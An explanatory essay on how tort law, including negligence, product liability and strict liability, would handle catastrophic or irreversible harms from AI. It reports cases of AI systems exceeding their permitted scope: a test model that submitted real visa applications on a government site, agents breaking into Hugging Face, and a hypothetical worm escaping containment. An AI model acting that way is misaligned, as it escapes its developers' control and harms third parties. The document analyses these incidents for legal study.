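# Liability for AI harms and whether it can handle catastrophic or irreversible incidents

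## How liability law works and when a harm is catastrophic or irreversible

Liability law makes people and companies answer for harm to others, usually by paying money. Most of it is tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, such as careless driving or botched surgery, for which the injured person can sue for money or a court order. It differs from a crime, which the state prosecutes. The same rules cover harms that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause, without any new legislation.

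The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, relies heavily on tort law to govern AI because it has few other rules for it. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung found hardly any US regulation of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. A few states have legislated since, but in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan still calls the regulation of AI development before harm occurs "anemic" and expects judge-made tort law to govern the field until that changes. Some governments and scholars want liability to be the main check on developers, the companies that train AI models. Others doubt that lawsuits can deal with a single incident that is too large for anyone to pay for or that nobody can undo. Much of the disagreement is about old legal rules that are not specific to AI.

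### What a claimant has to prove

The most general tort is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists four elements that a claimant must prove: the defendant owed a duty, the defendant breached it, the breach caused an injury, and the injury is of a kind that courts recognise.

Van der Merwe and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how the elements might apply to an AI developer. Researchers testing a powerful model prompt it to write a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's test environment, spreads to millions of computers and damages property around the world.

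Duty is easy to establish here. Everyone owes reasonable care to people whose bodies or property their activities foreseeably endanger, so a hospital whose machines fail can sue the developer even if the two never had a contract. Breach depends on whether the company contained the test as a reasonable company would have. To decide this, courts look at precedent and expert opinion. They also treat a departure from industry safety standards, or from a statute meant to prevent that sort of harm, as strong evidence of carelessness.

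Causation requires that the harm would not have happened but for the breach, and that the link between them is direct enough, which mostly means that the defendant could have foreseen an injury of that sort. AI companies know that models can pursue goals other than the ones people gave them, as Lior (2024) points out in *Holding AI Accountable*, but the particular failure is extremely hard to predict. Whether an injury counts as foreseeable therefore depends on how generally a court describes it. Lior favours a general description, because otherwise developers could escape liability by arguing that their own systems are unpredictable. Courts can choose either approach, and they sometimes call an injury unforeseeable when their real objection is that liability would be unfair.

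The last element, damage, includes physical injury and harm to property. Courts are much less willing to hear negligence claims for emotional harm alone or for purely financial loss, such as the revenue a business loses when its own premises are intact. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. Under existing negligence doctrine, the customer has no claim against anyone.

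Strict liability doesn't require a breach of duty, so the defendant must pay for the harm even after taking every reasonable care. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of flying rubble from a dynamite blast and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger. Lawyers call such activities abnormally dangerous because they are uncommon and remain very risky even when done carefully. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but courts rarely add new activities to this category. Courts also tend not to hold a manufacturer strictly liable on this ground once a dangerous object has left the manufacturer's control.

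Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm from defective products. The claimant must prove that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective at the time, and that the defect caused the injury. The claimant does not have to prove carelessness, and one reason courts give is that a business can usually bear or insure the loss better than its customer can. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014), the turn to strict liability dates from the 1960s, and in the 1980s many states began to limit what claimants could recover. Although the liability is called strict, the standards differ from state to state, and some come close to negligence.

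Courts have not settled whether product liability covers AI. No state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, according to Ramakrishnan, and services come under ordinary negligence. Product liability also depends on a sale or other commercial distribution, so it would not cover a stolen model or one that a developer uses only internally. Negligence is therefore the only form of liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Claimants have begun to test these rules. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the death of a teenager who had used a chatbot, a federal court in Florida refused in 2025 to dismiss the case. The parties then agreed to settle, so there will be no final judgment for later courts to follow.

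### Remedies, aims and the makers of the rules

A claimant who wins normally receives compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the loss. If a defendant causes $3,000 of damage to a house, the owner receives $3,000. Courts also award compensation for pain and suffering. If the defendant behaved outrageously, a court may add punitive damages to punish or deter. Constitutional limits and statutory caps can restrict either kind of damages.

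An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Courts award damages after a harm has occurred but can issue an injunction beforehand, so injunctions are important when money would be a poor substitute for what someone stands to lose. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) finds that US federal courts apply a special precautionary principle when considering temporary injunctions against irreparable environmental damage.

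These remedies have three aims that matter for very large harms: compensation, deterrence and vindication of rights. Compensation moves a loss from the victim to the injurer. Deterrence works before harm occurs, because people who expect to pay damages take more care. Vindication is harder to express in money. It comes from a court's public finding that the defendant wronged the claimant and owes them a remedy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) contrasts the economic analysis of tort law, historically the dominant theory, with rival theories based on justice, rights and duties. Ramakrishnan places justice between the parties at the core of tort doctrine, but thinks it plausible that preventing harm matters far more than justice between two litigants when the risk is gigantic, such as a biological catastrophe.

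In common-law countries, whose legal systems descend from England's, judges made most liability law by deciding cases and following earlier decisions. Continental European systems start from detailed civil codes. Judges can rule only on disputes brought to court, normally after someone has suffered harm, but a legislature can pass a statute before any harm occurs, and the statute overrides judge-made rules where they conflict. California, for instance, has barred defendants from arguing in their defence that an AI system acted autonomously. Tort law in the United States is mainly state law, so there are fifty versions of it. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ over a developer's liability for other people's misuse of its model, much as they already differ over gun manufacturers' liability for mass shootings.

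### When a precaution is worth its cost

Economists treat liability as a price on carelessness. Their usual starting point is *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a shipping accident case decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from its pier in New York, drifted into a tanker whose propeller tore a hole in it, and sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had been ashore for twenty-one hours.

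Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under this test, known as the Learned Hand formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand put no figures into the formula. Citing the short January days and the bustle of a wartime harbour, he concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

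Precautions seldom remove a risk altogether, so economists restate the test in terms of the difference a precaution makes. It is worth taking when its cost is below the reduction in probability multiplied by the loss:

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

where P₀ is the probability without the precaution and P₁ the probability with it.

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of disabling a regional power grid and causing $200 billion in losses. The expected loss is $200 million a year. A precaution costing $60 million a year, perhaps tighter limits on which systems the agent can reach, would halve the chance to 1 in 2,000 and the expected loss to $100 million. The precaution is worth taking because it reduces expected losses by more than it costs. The agent and the figures are hypothetical. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*,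 a 2026 essay from a legal research group, described the AI systems of the time as capable of hacking technology companies but "not yet willing or able" to disable the grid of the whole US Northeast.

A developer that expects to pay for the whole loss will reach the same answer out of self-interest and take the precaution, whether the rule is strict liability or negligence. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $200 million a year in damages without the precaution. With it, the total falls to $160 million, made up of $60 million for the precaution and $100 million for the remaining risk. Under negligence, a court applying Hand's test would hold the developer liable only if it had not taken the precaution, so the developer compares a cost of $60 million with expected damages of up to $200 million.

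The developer bears the remaining $100 million a year of risk under strict liability, but the people who depend on the grid bear it under negligence. This difference can determine whether the agent comes to market. If the agent earns $120 million a year before these costs, a careful developer makes money under negligence and loses money under strict liability. Keeping such an agent off the market seems right if its earnings reflect its full value to society, but they may not. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because stricter rules could suppress models that bring large benefits to people who never pay the developer.

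The precaution passes the test only if the yearly chance of a grid failure is above 6 in 10,000, and nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented event that precisely. The calculation also assumes that courts would hold the developer liable for the full $200 billion. Much of the cost of a blackout falls on businesses that suffer no physical damage, and courts may refuse to award damages for their lost revenue. If claimants could recover only half of the total, the precaution would cost the developer $60 million a year but reduce its expected damages by only $50 million, so a developer considering only its own liability would skip it. A developer without enough money to pay the full damages has the same incentive.

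### Catastrophic harm and irreversible harm

A harm is catastrophic if it comes from a single incident and is too large for the ordinary means of compensation to cover. A harm of any size is irreversible if no payment or later action can undo it. Writers on AI risk often conflate the two.

A $200 billion grid failure that leaves the equipment repairable is catastrophic but largely reversible, since engineers can restore power and factories can make up some of the lost output. Any deaths during the blackout would be irreversible. A single wrongful death is irreversible but not catastrophic. Courts routinely handle such cases by ordering payments to the family, though these can't compensate the person who died. Human extinction is both catastrophic and irreversible.

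Publishing model weights is a less obvious case. Weights are the numbers that determine how a trained model turns inputs into outputs. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can copy them, and no court order will recover every copy. The release is irreversible from that moment, although it has not yet hurt anyone and may never do so.

Sunstein distinguishes two useful meanings of irreversibility. He sets aside the trivial sense in which every loss is irreversible because time runs one way, even an afternoon spent on tennis instead of work. The first useful meaning is the loss of an option. An investor may buy land with gold under it even when mining would cost too much today, because owning the land allows mining later. Similarly, a regulator who does not yet know how bad a harm will be should be willing to pay something to keep the power to prevent it. Releasing a model's weights gives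 up an option in this sense, since a developer that keeps them private can still withdraw the model next year. The second meaning is a loss that differs in kind from anything money buys, such as the extinction of a species. A death or the end of humanity is also a loss of this kind.

Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) also proposed separate principles for the two kinds of risk. Under his principles, regulators should pay to keep open the option of preventing an irreversible harm later if its size and likelihood are unknown. They should take special precautions against the worst case when the harm could be catastrophic.

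*California SB 53* (2025), a law on safety planning and disclosure by frontier developers, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by escaping the control of its developer or user; or by acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The definition excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government.

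These thresholds measure the size of an incident and are a poor guide to whether anyone could pay for it. A large technology company can pay $1 billion, but the hypothetical grid failure would cost 200 times as much. The dollar threshold also counts only property damage, so a blackout that mainly caused businesses to lose revenue might not qualify unless more than 50 people died or were seriously injured. Reversibility is not a criterion either, so an incident that killed 40 people and destroyed little property would not qualify, even though the deaths are irreversible.

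Alarming events can fall well below the legal threshold. In 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked into secure systems at Hugging Face, an AI infrastructure provider. LawAI concluded that the breach probably did not count as a "critical safety incident", which developers must report under the Californian law. Such an event may still serve as a warning shot, a smaller and compensable incident that reveals the risk of a much larger one.

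### Three limits that a harm can pass

Liability law can still work for a wrongful death, even though the death is irreversible. Most companies can pay the damages, and the prospect of paying can make them careful. With very large harms, the law's different aims fail one after another.

Damages cannot give a company a financial reason to avoid harm beyond its own worth, as van der Merwe and colleagues observe, because it can lose no more than it owns. A disaster ten times the size of its assets costs its shareholders no more than one that just exhausts them. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it owns too little to pay the damages a court could order. Its victims may still receive full compensation if an insurer or the state makes up the difference, and a court can still find that the company wronged them.

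A court cannot secure full compensation for victims when their losses exceed what insurers and governments can pay. Insurance policies cap payouts. Governments can pay much more, but during a disaster they have other urgent needs to fund, and their tax revenue may be falling. Judges may not order full payment anyway, since they sometimes limit liability for very large harms on the ground that "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability is unfair. A court can still offer some vindication by hearing the evidence and naming the party responsible, and a survivor may value that finding even if the award covers only a small fraction of the loss.

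Vindication through a lawsuit needs a claimant, a defendant and a working court. Human extinction would remove all three. A collapse of government, or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems, could leave many people alive but no court able to help them. The people who run AI companies would suffer the same outcome, which gives them a reason to be careful, but the threat of a later lawsuit could not strengthen that reason.

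## The case for letting courts develop the rules

Most lawsuits over AI so far concern harms well within these limits, and many lawyers think courts can handle them under existing law. Judges would decide case by case what developers owe to injured people, as they once did for carmakers and newspapers. This position is old in legal theory, and in the autumn of 2026 it came close to being US government policy.

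### The US administration's preference for existing law

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the leading AI companies to slow down together. He asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so the companies could discuss safety standards. Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned a House committee against exempting AI companies from liability. He testified that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Wright 2026, *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*).

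Bessent went further on television the following week. He imagined a lab employee who puts the chance of an extinction-level event at 10% while the lab asks the government to relieve it of liability. He said the administration would refuse and that the labs "can slow down any time they want to". In the same interview, which Pringle (2026) covered in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible for the attack on Hugging Face by the company's agents.

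David Sacks, the White House's AI czar until March and still a presidential adviser, had already answered Amodei. He wrote that the companies were free to slow down but should stop asking for an antitrust waiver or an approval process that supersedes product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Approval can have that effect. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device before sale blocks most state-law claims that the device was unsafe. A licence for AI models could do the same if Congress wrote the law that way.

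But the waiver Amodei requested concerned antitrust law and would have left the companies liable for injuries. An Illinois bill that OpenAI supported came much closer to a liability shield. According to Wright, it would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people.

Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing, which was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, had found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. On October 9 the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force, responded by telling companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm". It added that it would not tolerate delay or a failure to take responsibility (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).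 The task force called disclosure a national security obligation but named no penalty or means of enforcement (Aydogan 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Officials then began designing a reporting process, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

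Judges made most product liability law, so anyone who prefers it to new rules is leaving much of the detail to courts. The October warning comes from a different tradition, that of reporting duties, which apply even when nobody has a claim for damages. Fear of being sued can make companies report less. In November the task force itself discussed how to get operators of critical infrastructure to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

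Legal experts told Eastland that few precedents settle who pays for the damage when an AI agent goes wrong, or how careful its developer must be. Supporters of the common law can answer that its rules usually start with few precedents.

### How judges created a duty and a right

For most of the nineteenth century, a person hurt by a badly made product could usually sue only the seller they bought it from. In the leading case, the English decision *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), a mail coach broke down and lamed its driver. The court would not let him sue the contractor who had promised the Postmaster General to keep the coach in repair, because the driver had no contract with that contractor. The judges feared that if they allowed such suits, there would be no limit to them.

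New York's courts then began to make exceptions. In *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852), a drug supplier had put a dandelion label on a jar of belladonna, a poison. The jar passed through two dealers before a woman took the poison and nearly died. The court held the supplier liable anyway, because a mislabelled poison put lives in imminent danger. Later judges had to decide which other products were dangerous enough to justify an exception. They allowed claims over a painters' scaffold and an exploding coffee urn, but rejected claims over a flywheel and a steam boiler.

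Donald MacPherson was thrown from his Buick when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled and the car collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from a supplier and sold the car to a dealer, so it had no contract with MacPherson, but it could have found the defect by a reasonable inspection. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo of the New York Court of Appeals noted that the dealer, who did have a contract with Buick, was about the only person almost certain not to drive the car. He treated the old exceptions to the contract requirement as examples of a broader principle. A manufacturer owes a duty of care if its product is reasonably certain to endanger life when carelessly made, and if it knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without testing it again.

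No legislature had to act, and the principle was general enough to cover products that did not exist in 1916. It is the basis for the duty that AI developers owe to strangers. But the courts moved slowly. *MacPherson* came 64 years after the poison case, and Massachusetts courts did not adopt its rule until 1946.

Courts have created new rights in much the same way. In 1890 two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, published "The Right to Privacy" in the *Harvard Law Review*. Faster cameras and a more intrusive press had made it easy to expose people's private lives, and no recognised tort covered a story that was intrusive but true. Warren and Brandeis collected cases in which judges had stopped the publication of private letters and etchings, usually on the grounds that they were protecting property or enforcing a confidence. The article argued that these grounds explained the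 decisions poorly, since the writer of a worthless letter could still block its publication, and that the judges were really protecting a right to be let alone.

New York's highest court refused to recognise a right to privacy in 1902. A flour company had printed a young woman's portrait on about 25,000 advertisements without her consent, and the majority thought that a remedy would bring a flood of lawsuits and was a matter for the legislature. The legislature passed a narrow statute the next year. In 1905 Georgia's Supreme Court recognised the right in a case about an artist whose photograph had appeared in an insurance advertisement. Most other states eventually sided with Georgia. By 1960 there were more than 300 decisions, which the legal scholar William Prosser sorted into four separate privacy torts.

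Warren and Brandeis's idea spread because states could try different rules and learn from one another. But New York's legislature protected people from such advertisements two years before Georgia's court did, and people whose claims failed in the meantime went without a remedy. In both histories, each injury was small enough for society to absorb while judges decided what the rule should be.

### Why judges might do better than legislators

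The usual argument for courts starts with the claim that judges have better information than legislators. A judge rules after the event, with sworn witnesses, experts on both sides and internal documents the defendant had to hand over, while a legislator writing rules for a new technology has to guess how people will use it. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that much useful knowledge is local and changes quickly, so no central body can collect it. Dickinson finds the same cycle of wonder, fear and legislation in responses to the printing press, the elevator and ChatGPT, and concludes that lawmakers often settle legal questions before anyone understands them.

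Litigation can also produce information that other institutions use. Sharkey (2024) wants the US regulator of medical devices to rely less on approving AI devices before sale and more on monitoring them in use. She expects product liability suits to keep uncovering facts and deterring carelessness, especially during the transition.

Judges can also fit a rule to its setting. They need only decide the case in front of them, and a later court can limit that decision if the next case differs in a relevant way. In *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms*, Jamison and Chelle (2026) find that courts have mostly applied existing doctrines to AI and looked for the people behind the technology. Jamison and Chelle value this approach because it avoids locking early assumptions about AI into law. They also warn that litigation is slow and expensive, and that it leaves businesses with a patchwork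 of precedents.

Courts also do not need prior agreement about AI. A judge has to rule on a properly argued claim even if the experts disagree, while a bill fails unless a majority supports it. Dickinson cites a count of more than 150 AI bills proposed in the 2023–24 Congress, but in May 2026 Jamison and Chelle wrote that Congress had yet to act.

Supporters also think courts are harder for companies to capture than agencies are. An industry has a strong interest in its regulator's rules, while the harm from bad rules is spread thinly across everyone else. Dickinson therefore expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to restrain them. Judges, by contrast, hear all kinds of disputes and can't discuss a pending case privately with one side. That protection is incomplete, since many American states elect their judges and companies can contribute to the campaigns.

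Two economics papers from 1977 suggest that the common law may improve even if judges have no special wisdom. In these papers, a rule is efficient if it minimizes the combined cost of accidents and precautions. In *Why Is the Common Law Efficient?*, Paul Rubin argued that inefficient rules give somebody a strong reason to keep going to court.

Suppose delivery drones damage roofs and the law makes homeowners bear the loss. Their insurers pay out $10 million a year, although drone makers could prevent the damage for $4 million. Making the drone makers liable would save the insurers $10 million a year and cost the makers $4 million, so the insurers can afford to spend more on bringing test cases than the makers can on resisting them. Once a court has changed the rule, the makers would gain less from reversing it than the insurers would lose.

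Rubin's mechanism depends on both sides caring about future cases. If only one side does, he expected precedent to drift in its favour. This weakens the claim that courts resist capture, because an AI developer expects to be in court many times but an injured person will probably sue only once. The developer can settle the cases it is likely to lose and fight the others to judgment. Insurers and specialist law firms also return to court, so they can offset this advantage, but they tend to pick profitable claims.

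George Priest, in *The Common Law Process and the Selection of Efficient Rules*, did not need anyone to care about precedent. Inefficient rules cause larger losses, he argued, and people are less willing to settle when more is at stake. Judges therefore see inefficient rules more often. Imagine that litigants challenge 20% of inefficient rules each year and 5% of efficient ones, and that judges decide whether to replace a challenged rule by tossing a coin. They then replace 10% of the inefficient rules and 2.5% of the efficient ones. In the long run, the share of rules that are efficient settles at

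0.10 / (0.10 + 0.025) = 80%

even though the judges cannot tell good rules from bad. With these invented figures, an inefficient rule lasts ten years on average. The process needs repeated disputes under the same rule, and it responds only to losses that bring people to court. A risk that has not yet hurt anyone exerts no pressure.

### Which doctrine for which use of AI

Much of the doubt about applying old doctrines to AI comes from the "black box" problem, which is that nobody can reliably see why a model behaved as it did. In their February 2026 paper *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey reply that many torts do not require knowing this. Negligence depends on the company's conduct, and a design defect claim depends on the product. If a self-driving car hits a cyclist, for example, a court can consider, without reconstructing the software's decision, whether more testing or a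 safer design would have prevented the crash. Abraham and Sharkey use self-driving cars and chatbots as their early cases, and they include defamation and invasion of privacy among the usable torts. They limit their argument to forms of liability that depend on outcomes and not on anyone's state of mind.

Abraham and Sharkey see a harder problem in choosing between one rule for all AI and several. Over the centuries tort law has moved from many specialised rules towards a nearly uniform standard of care, and they think AI requires a move in the other direction. They oppose treating every AI system as a product, treating every system as a service under negligence law, and granting a general immunity modelled on Section 230, the 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or a scheme created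 by a legislature, depending on the use and the type of harm.

There is a clear case for applying different liability rules to different uses of AI. A carmaker sells thousands of vehicles running the same software, so a court can sensibly compare that software's design with a safer one. A doctor who consults a chatbot about a single patient is exercising professional judgment, which courts already assess under negligence. General-purpose models complicate matters because one model can serve both the carmaker and the doctor, and a court would have to classify each use separately. Abraham and Sharkey regard it as an open question whether tort law can apply such different rules to what looks like one subject. They also include schemes that legislatures create, so they do not leave everything to judges.

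Lior sees less need for anything new and would extend existing doctrines to AI, including respondeat superior, under which an employer answers for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. An AI agent has no private life and no money, so Lior would treat it as always on duty and make its principal pay. The principal is whoever has the most power to supervise and direct the agent, often the developer at first and increasingly the operator as use spreads. If several parties share control, each would be liable for the whole loss. A Canadian tribunal used similar reasoning in 2024 when it rejected Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal made the airline honour a discount that the chatbot had promised.

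Lior's other candidate is market share liability, for victims who cannot tell which company's system hurt them. California's Supreme Court devised it in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) for women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy. The injuries appeared years later, when the manufacturer often could not be identified, so each company paid according to its market share. Courts have rarely used the doctrine for anything else, partly because it suits interchangeable products. Lior thinks AI models are similar enough, and the industry concentrated enough, for the doctrine to apply.

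Lior also predicts that AI law will follow a pattern in which courts tend to impose strict liability on a new technology while its dangers are unclear, then relax the standard to negligence as people come to understand and value it. Lior thinks AI should start under strict liability because people don't yet agree on the figures that the Learned Hand formula needs. History offers mixed support for the prediction. An early American court held a balloonist liable for a trampled garden without proof of carelessness. But in 1907 a Georgia court refused to class cars with ferocious animals, and most American courts have judged driving by negligence since.

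The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, may influence which doctrines courts choose. It is best known for its Restatements, which organise existing case law and which American judges often follow. For AI it is drafting Principles, which leave more room to recommend new rules where there are few decided cases. Judges can adopt them without waiting for a legislature, but don't have to. Mark Geistfeld, the law professor who leads the drafting, discussed the project on a law firm's podcast (Ballard Spahr, *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*, 2026). Many tort scholars believe that the opacity of AI makes negligence and defects too hard to prove, so companies should be strictly liable. Geistfeld considers the mainstream theory behind this conclusion decisively biased towards strict liability (*Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*).

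### How the position deals with very large harms

Supporters of this position differ in how seriously they take catastrophe. Sacks has suggested that fears of AI harming people are overblown and told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), "I think this is becoming a panic." If he is right, the difficulty courts would have with an enormous loss matters little. Bessent was willing to discuss extinction, but he answered that the labs must remain responsible. He did not address the fact that nobody would be left to collect damages after an extinction. Refusing labs a liability shield also gives them no added incentive to avoid the part of a loss that exceeds their assets.

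Dickinson holds that the core problems of AI are not different enough from older ones to require radical changes in the law. That is plausible for fraud and road accidents, but much less plausible for an event that could leave no solvent defendant or working court. Jamison and Chelle write about hiring, defamation, copyright and a death linked to a chatbot, and do not discuss catastrophe.

Lior counts catastrophe among the foreseeable risks of AI, citing Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that destroys the world to make paperclips, but does not consider damages larger than the developer's assets. Making a principal pay solves the problem of an AI agent with no money, but leaves open what happens when the principal runs out of money too. Lior looks to insurers to compensate victims and encourage care, but does not address the limits on what they will cover. In Abraham and Sharkey's framework, whether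 liability is reasonable depends partly on whether insurance is available, and a very large loss would be the hardest case for that part of the framework.

The best argument for letting courts develop the rules is that rulings on small incidents can prevent large ones. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's carelessly run test and damages a few companies' computers. If a court finds the developer negligent, other developers have to contain their own tests better or risk the same result, and better containment also reduces the chance of a much larger escape. This works for dangers that first cause smaller incidents in the same way, but it does little for a danger whose first serious instance is the catastrophe, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

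None of this shows that courts should act alone. Marcus (2026), a prominent critic of the AI industry, supports holding developers liable, but in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* he objects to treating liability as an argument against regulation. The visa applications show one reason to want both. A model acted on a live government website without permission, but the State Department processed none of the applications and found no damage to its systems. There was probably nothing to sue for, so a court was unlikely to rule on how the developer should have contained the model.

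## The case for strict liability and punitive damages for risk

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, also wants liability to be the main check on AI developers, but thinks existing law is too weak. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes two changes. Developers of the most advanced systems would pay for the harm they cause even if they had been careful. And if a system caused a small harm in a way that could easily have ended in disaster, its developer would also pay for the risk of that disaster.

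Strict liability for AI has since attracted wider support. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) links this support to a run of incidents with AI agents and to AI companies' own warnings. It cites an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic had privately begun planning for the backlash to a catastrophic incident. Charging developers for disasters that did not happen would change the law much more than strict liability would.

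### Two gaps in existing law

A claimant who alleges negligence has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have prevented the injury. Weil thinks this will often be impossible, because nobody yet knows which precautions would make advanced AI safe. In one of Weil's examples, OpenAI does all the usual safety training and testing before releasing a model, but someone gets around the safeguards and uses the model to run a huge internet scam. OpenAI would probably not be liable, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were likely to fail.

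Courts also tend to examine how people carry out an activity, not whether they should have done it at all. After a road accident, a court will consider whether the driver of an SUV was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians or whether a smaller car would have done. For an AI company, the equivalent choices are whether to build a certain kind of system and whether to release it now or in six months. Weil explained on the AI risk podcast AXRP, in the episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that product liability has a similar weakness, because most design defect claims require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury.

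Practising lawyers have begun to raise the same doubt. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne suggests that negligence may be the wrong framework for AI agents if reasonable care cannot remove the risk they pose to third parties.

The other gap concerns harms too large to compensate. On AXRP, Weil described a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Its expected gain is $50 billion. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, which makes eight billion lives worth $80 quadrillion, so the expected loss of life is worth $80 billion. The gamble is therefore bad for the world, even ignoring future generations. But it still attracts the company, which can lose no more than it owns, and strict liability alone would not change that.

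### Frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity

Weil would have courts treat training and deploying frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, so that claimants would not have to prove carelessness. The doctrine goes back to an English case, *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine through disused shafts. The mill owner had to pay even though he had not been careless.

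The American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts lists six factors for a court to weigh:

- how high the risk of harm is
- how serious the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it is unsuited to the place where it happens
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

The Restatement (Third) reduces these to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

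The older test gives a mixed result for frontier AI. The possible harm is very serious, but a court could find that AI has great value to the community. Location hardly matters for software that can do damage anywhere. Weil relies on the newer test, which leaves out location and value, and argues that training and deploying frontier models is clearly uncommon because it takes enormous computing resources. The Restatement's commentary weakens this argument. It treats gas mains and power lines as common, even when a single company runs them, because they are everywhere in the community. A court could take the same view of AI systems that much of the public uses, though training a new frontier model is easier to call uncommon than deploying one.

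The condition about reasonable care is harder to satisfy. Weil believes the evidence supports the claim that a highly significant risk remains even with reasonable care, but expects this to be controversial. Weil also writes that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation".

A court might refuse to impose strict liability, as a US federal appeals court did in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990). In 1979 a railway tank car had leaked a toxic, flammable chemical near Chicago, and the railroad that had to pay for the clean-up sued the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that careful handling of the tank car would have prevented the leak, so negligence law was adequate.

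In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) calls the attack on Hugging Face a perfect example of an abnormally dangerous activity. The example is difficult to square with Posner's reasoning, because the facts Porcaro reports suggest ordinary carelessness: OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards and took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. A better test case would be a developer that used every known safeguard and still lost control of its system.

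Porcaro acknowledges that the doctrine has traditionally covered only physical harm, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face took data. He thinks courts could extend it, especially when a cyberattack leads to physical damage, or that state legislatures could do so by statute. The harm must also result from the danger that makes the activity abnormal. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954), blasting frightened mother minks on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their kittens. The court refused to hold the blasters strictly liable because the risk of frightening mink is not what makes blasting unusually dangerous. A developer might similarly be strictly liable for an agent that escapes its control but not for a chatbot that libels someone.

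Weil is mildly optimistic that courts could take this step, though they would not do so by default. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, also argues that strict liability suits AI, because its creators admit they do not know what it can do.

The usual objection to strict liability is that it would hold back a valuable technology. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that it deters only projects whose expected harm outweighs their benefits. If AI brings benefits that developers can't charge for, Weil would rather governments subsidise those benefits directly than let developers leave other people to bear the risks. Subsidies work only if governments can identify the valuable projects and pay for them.

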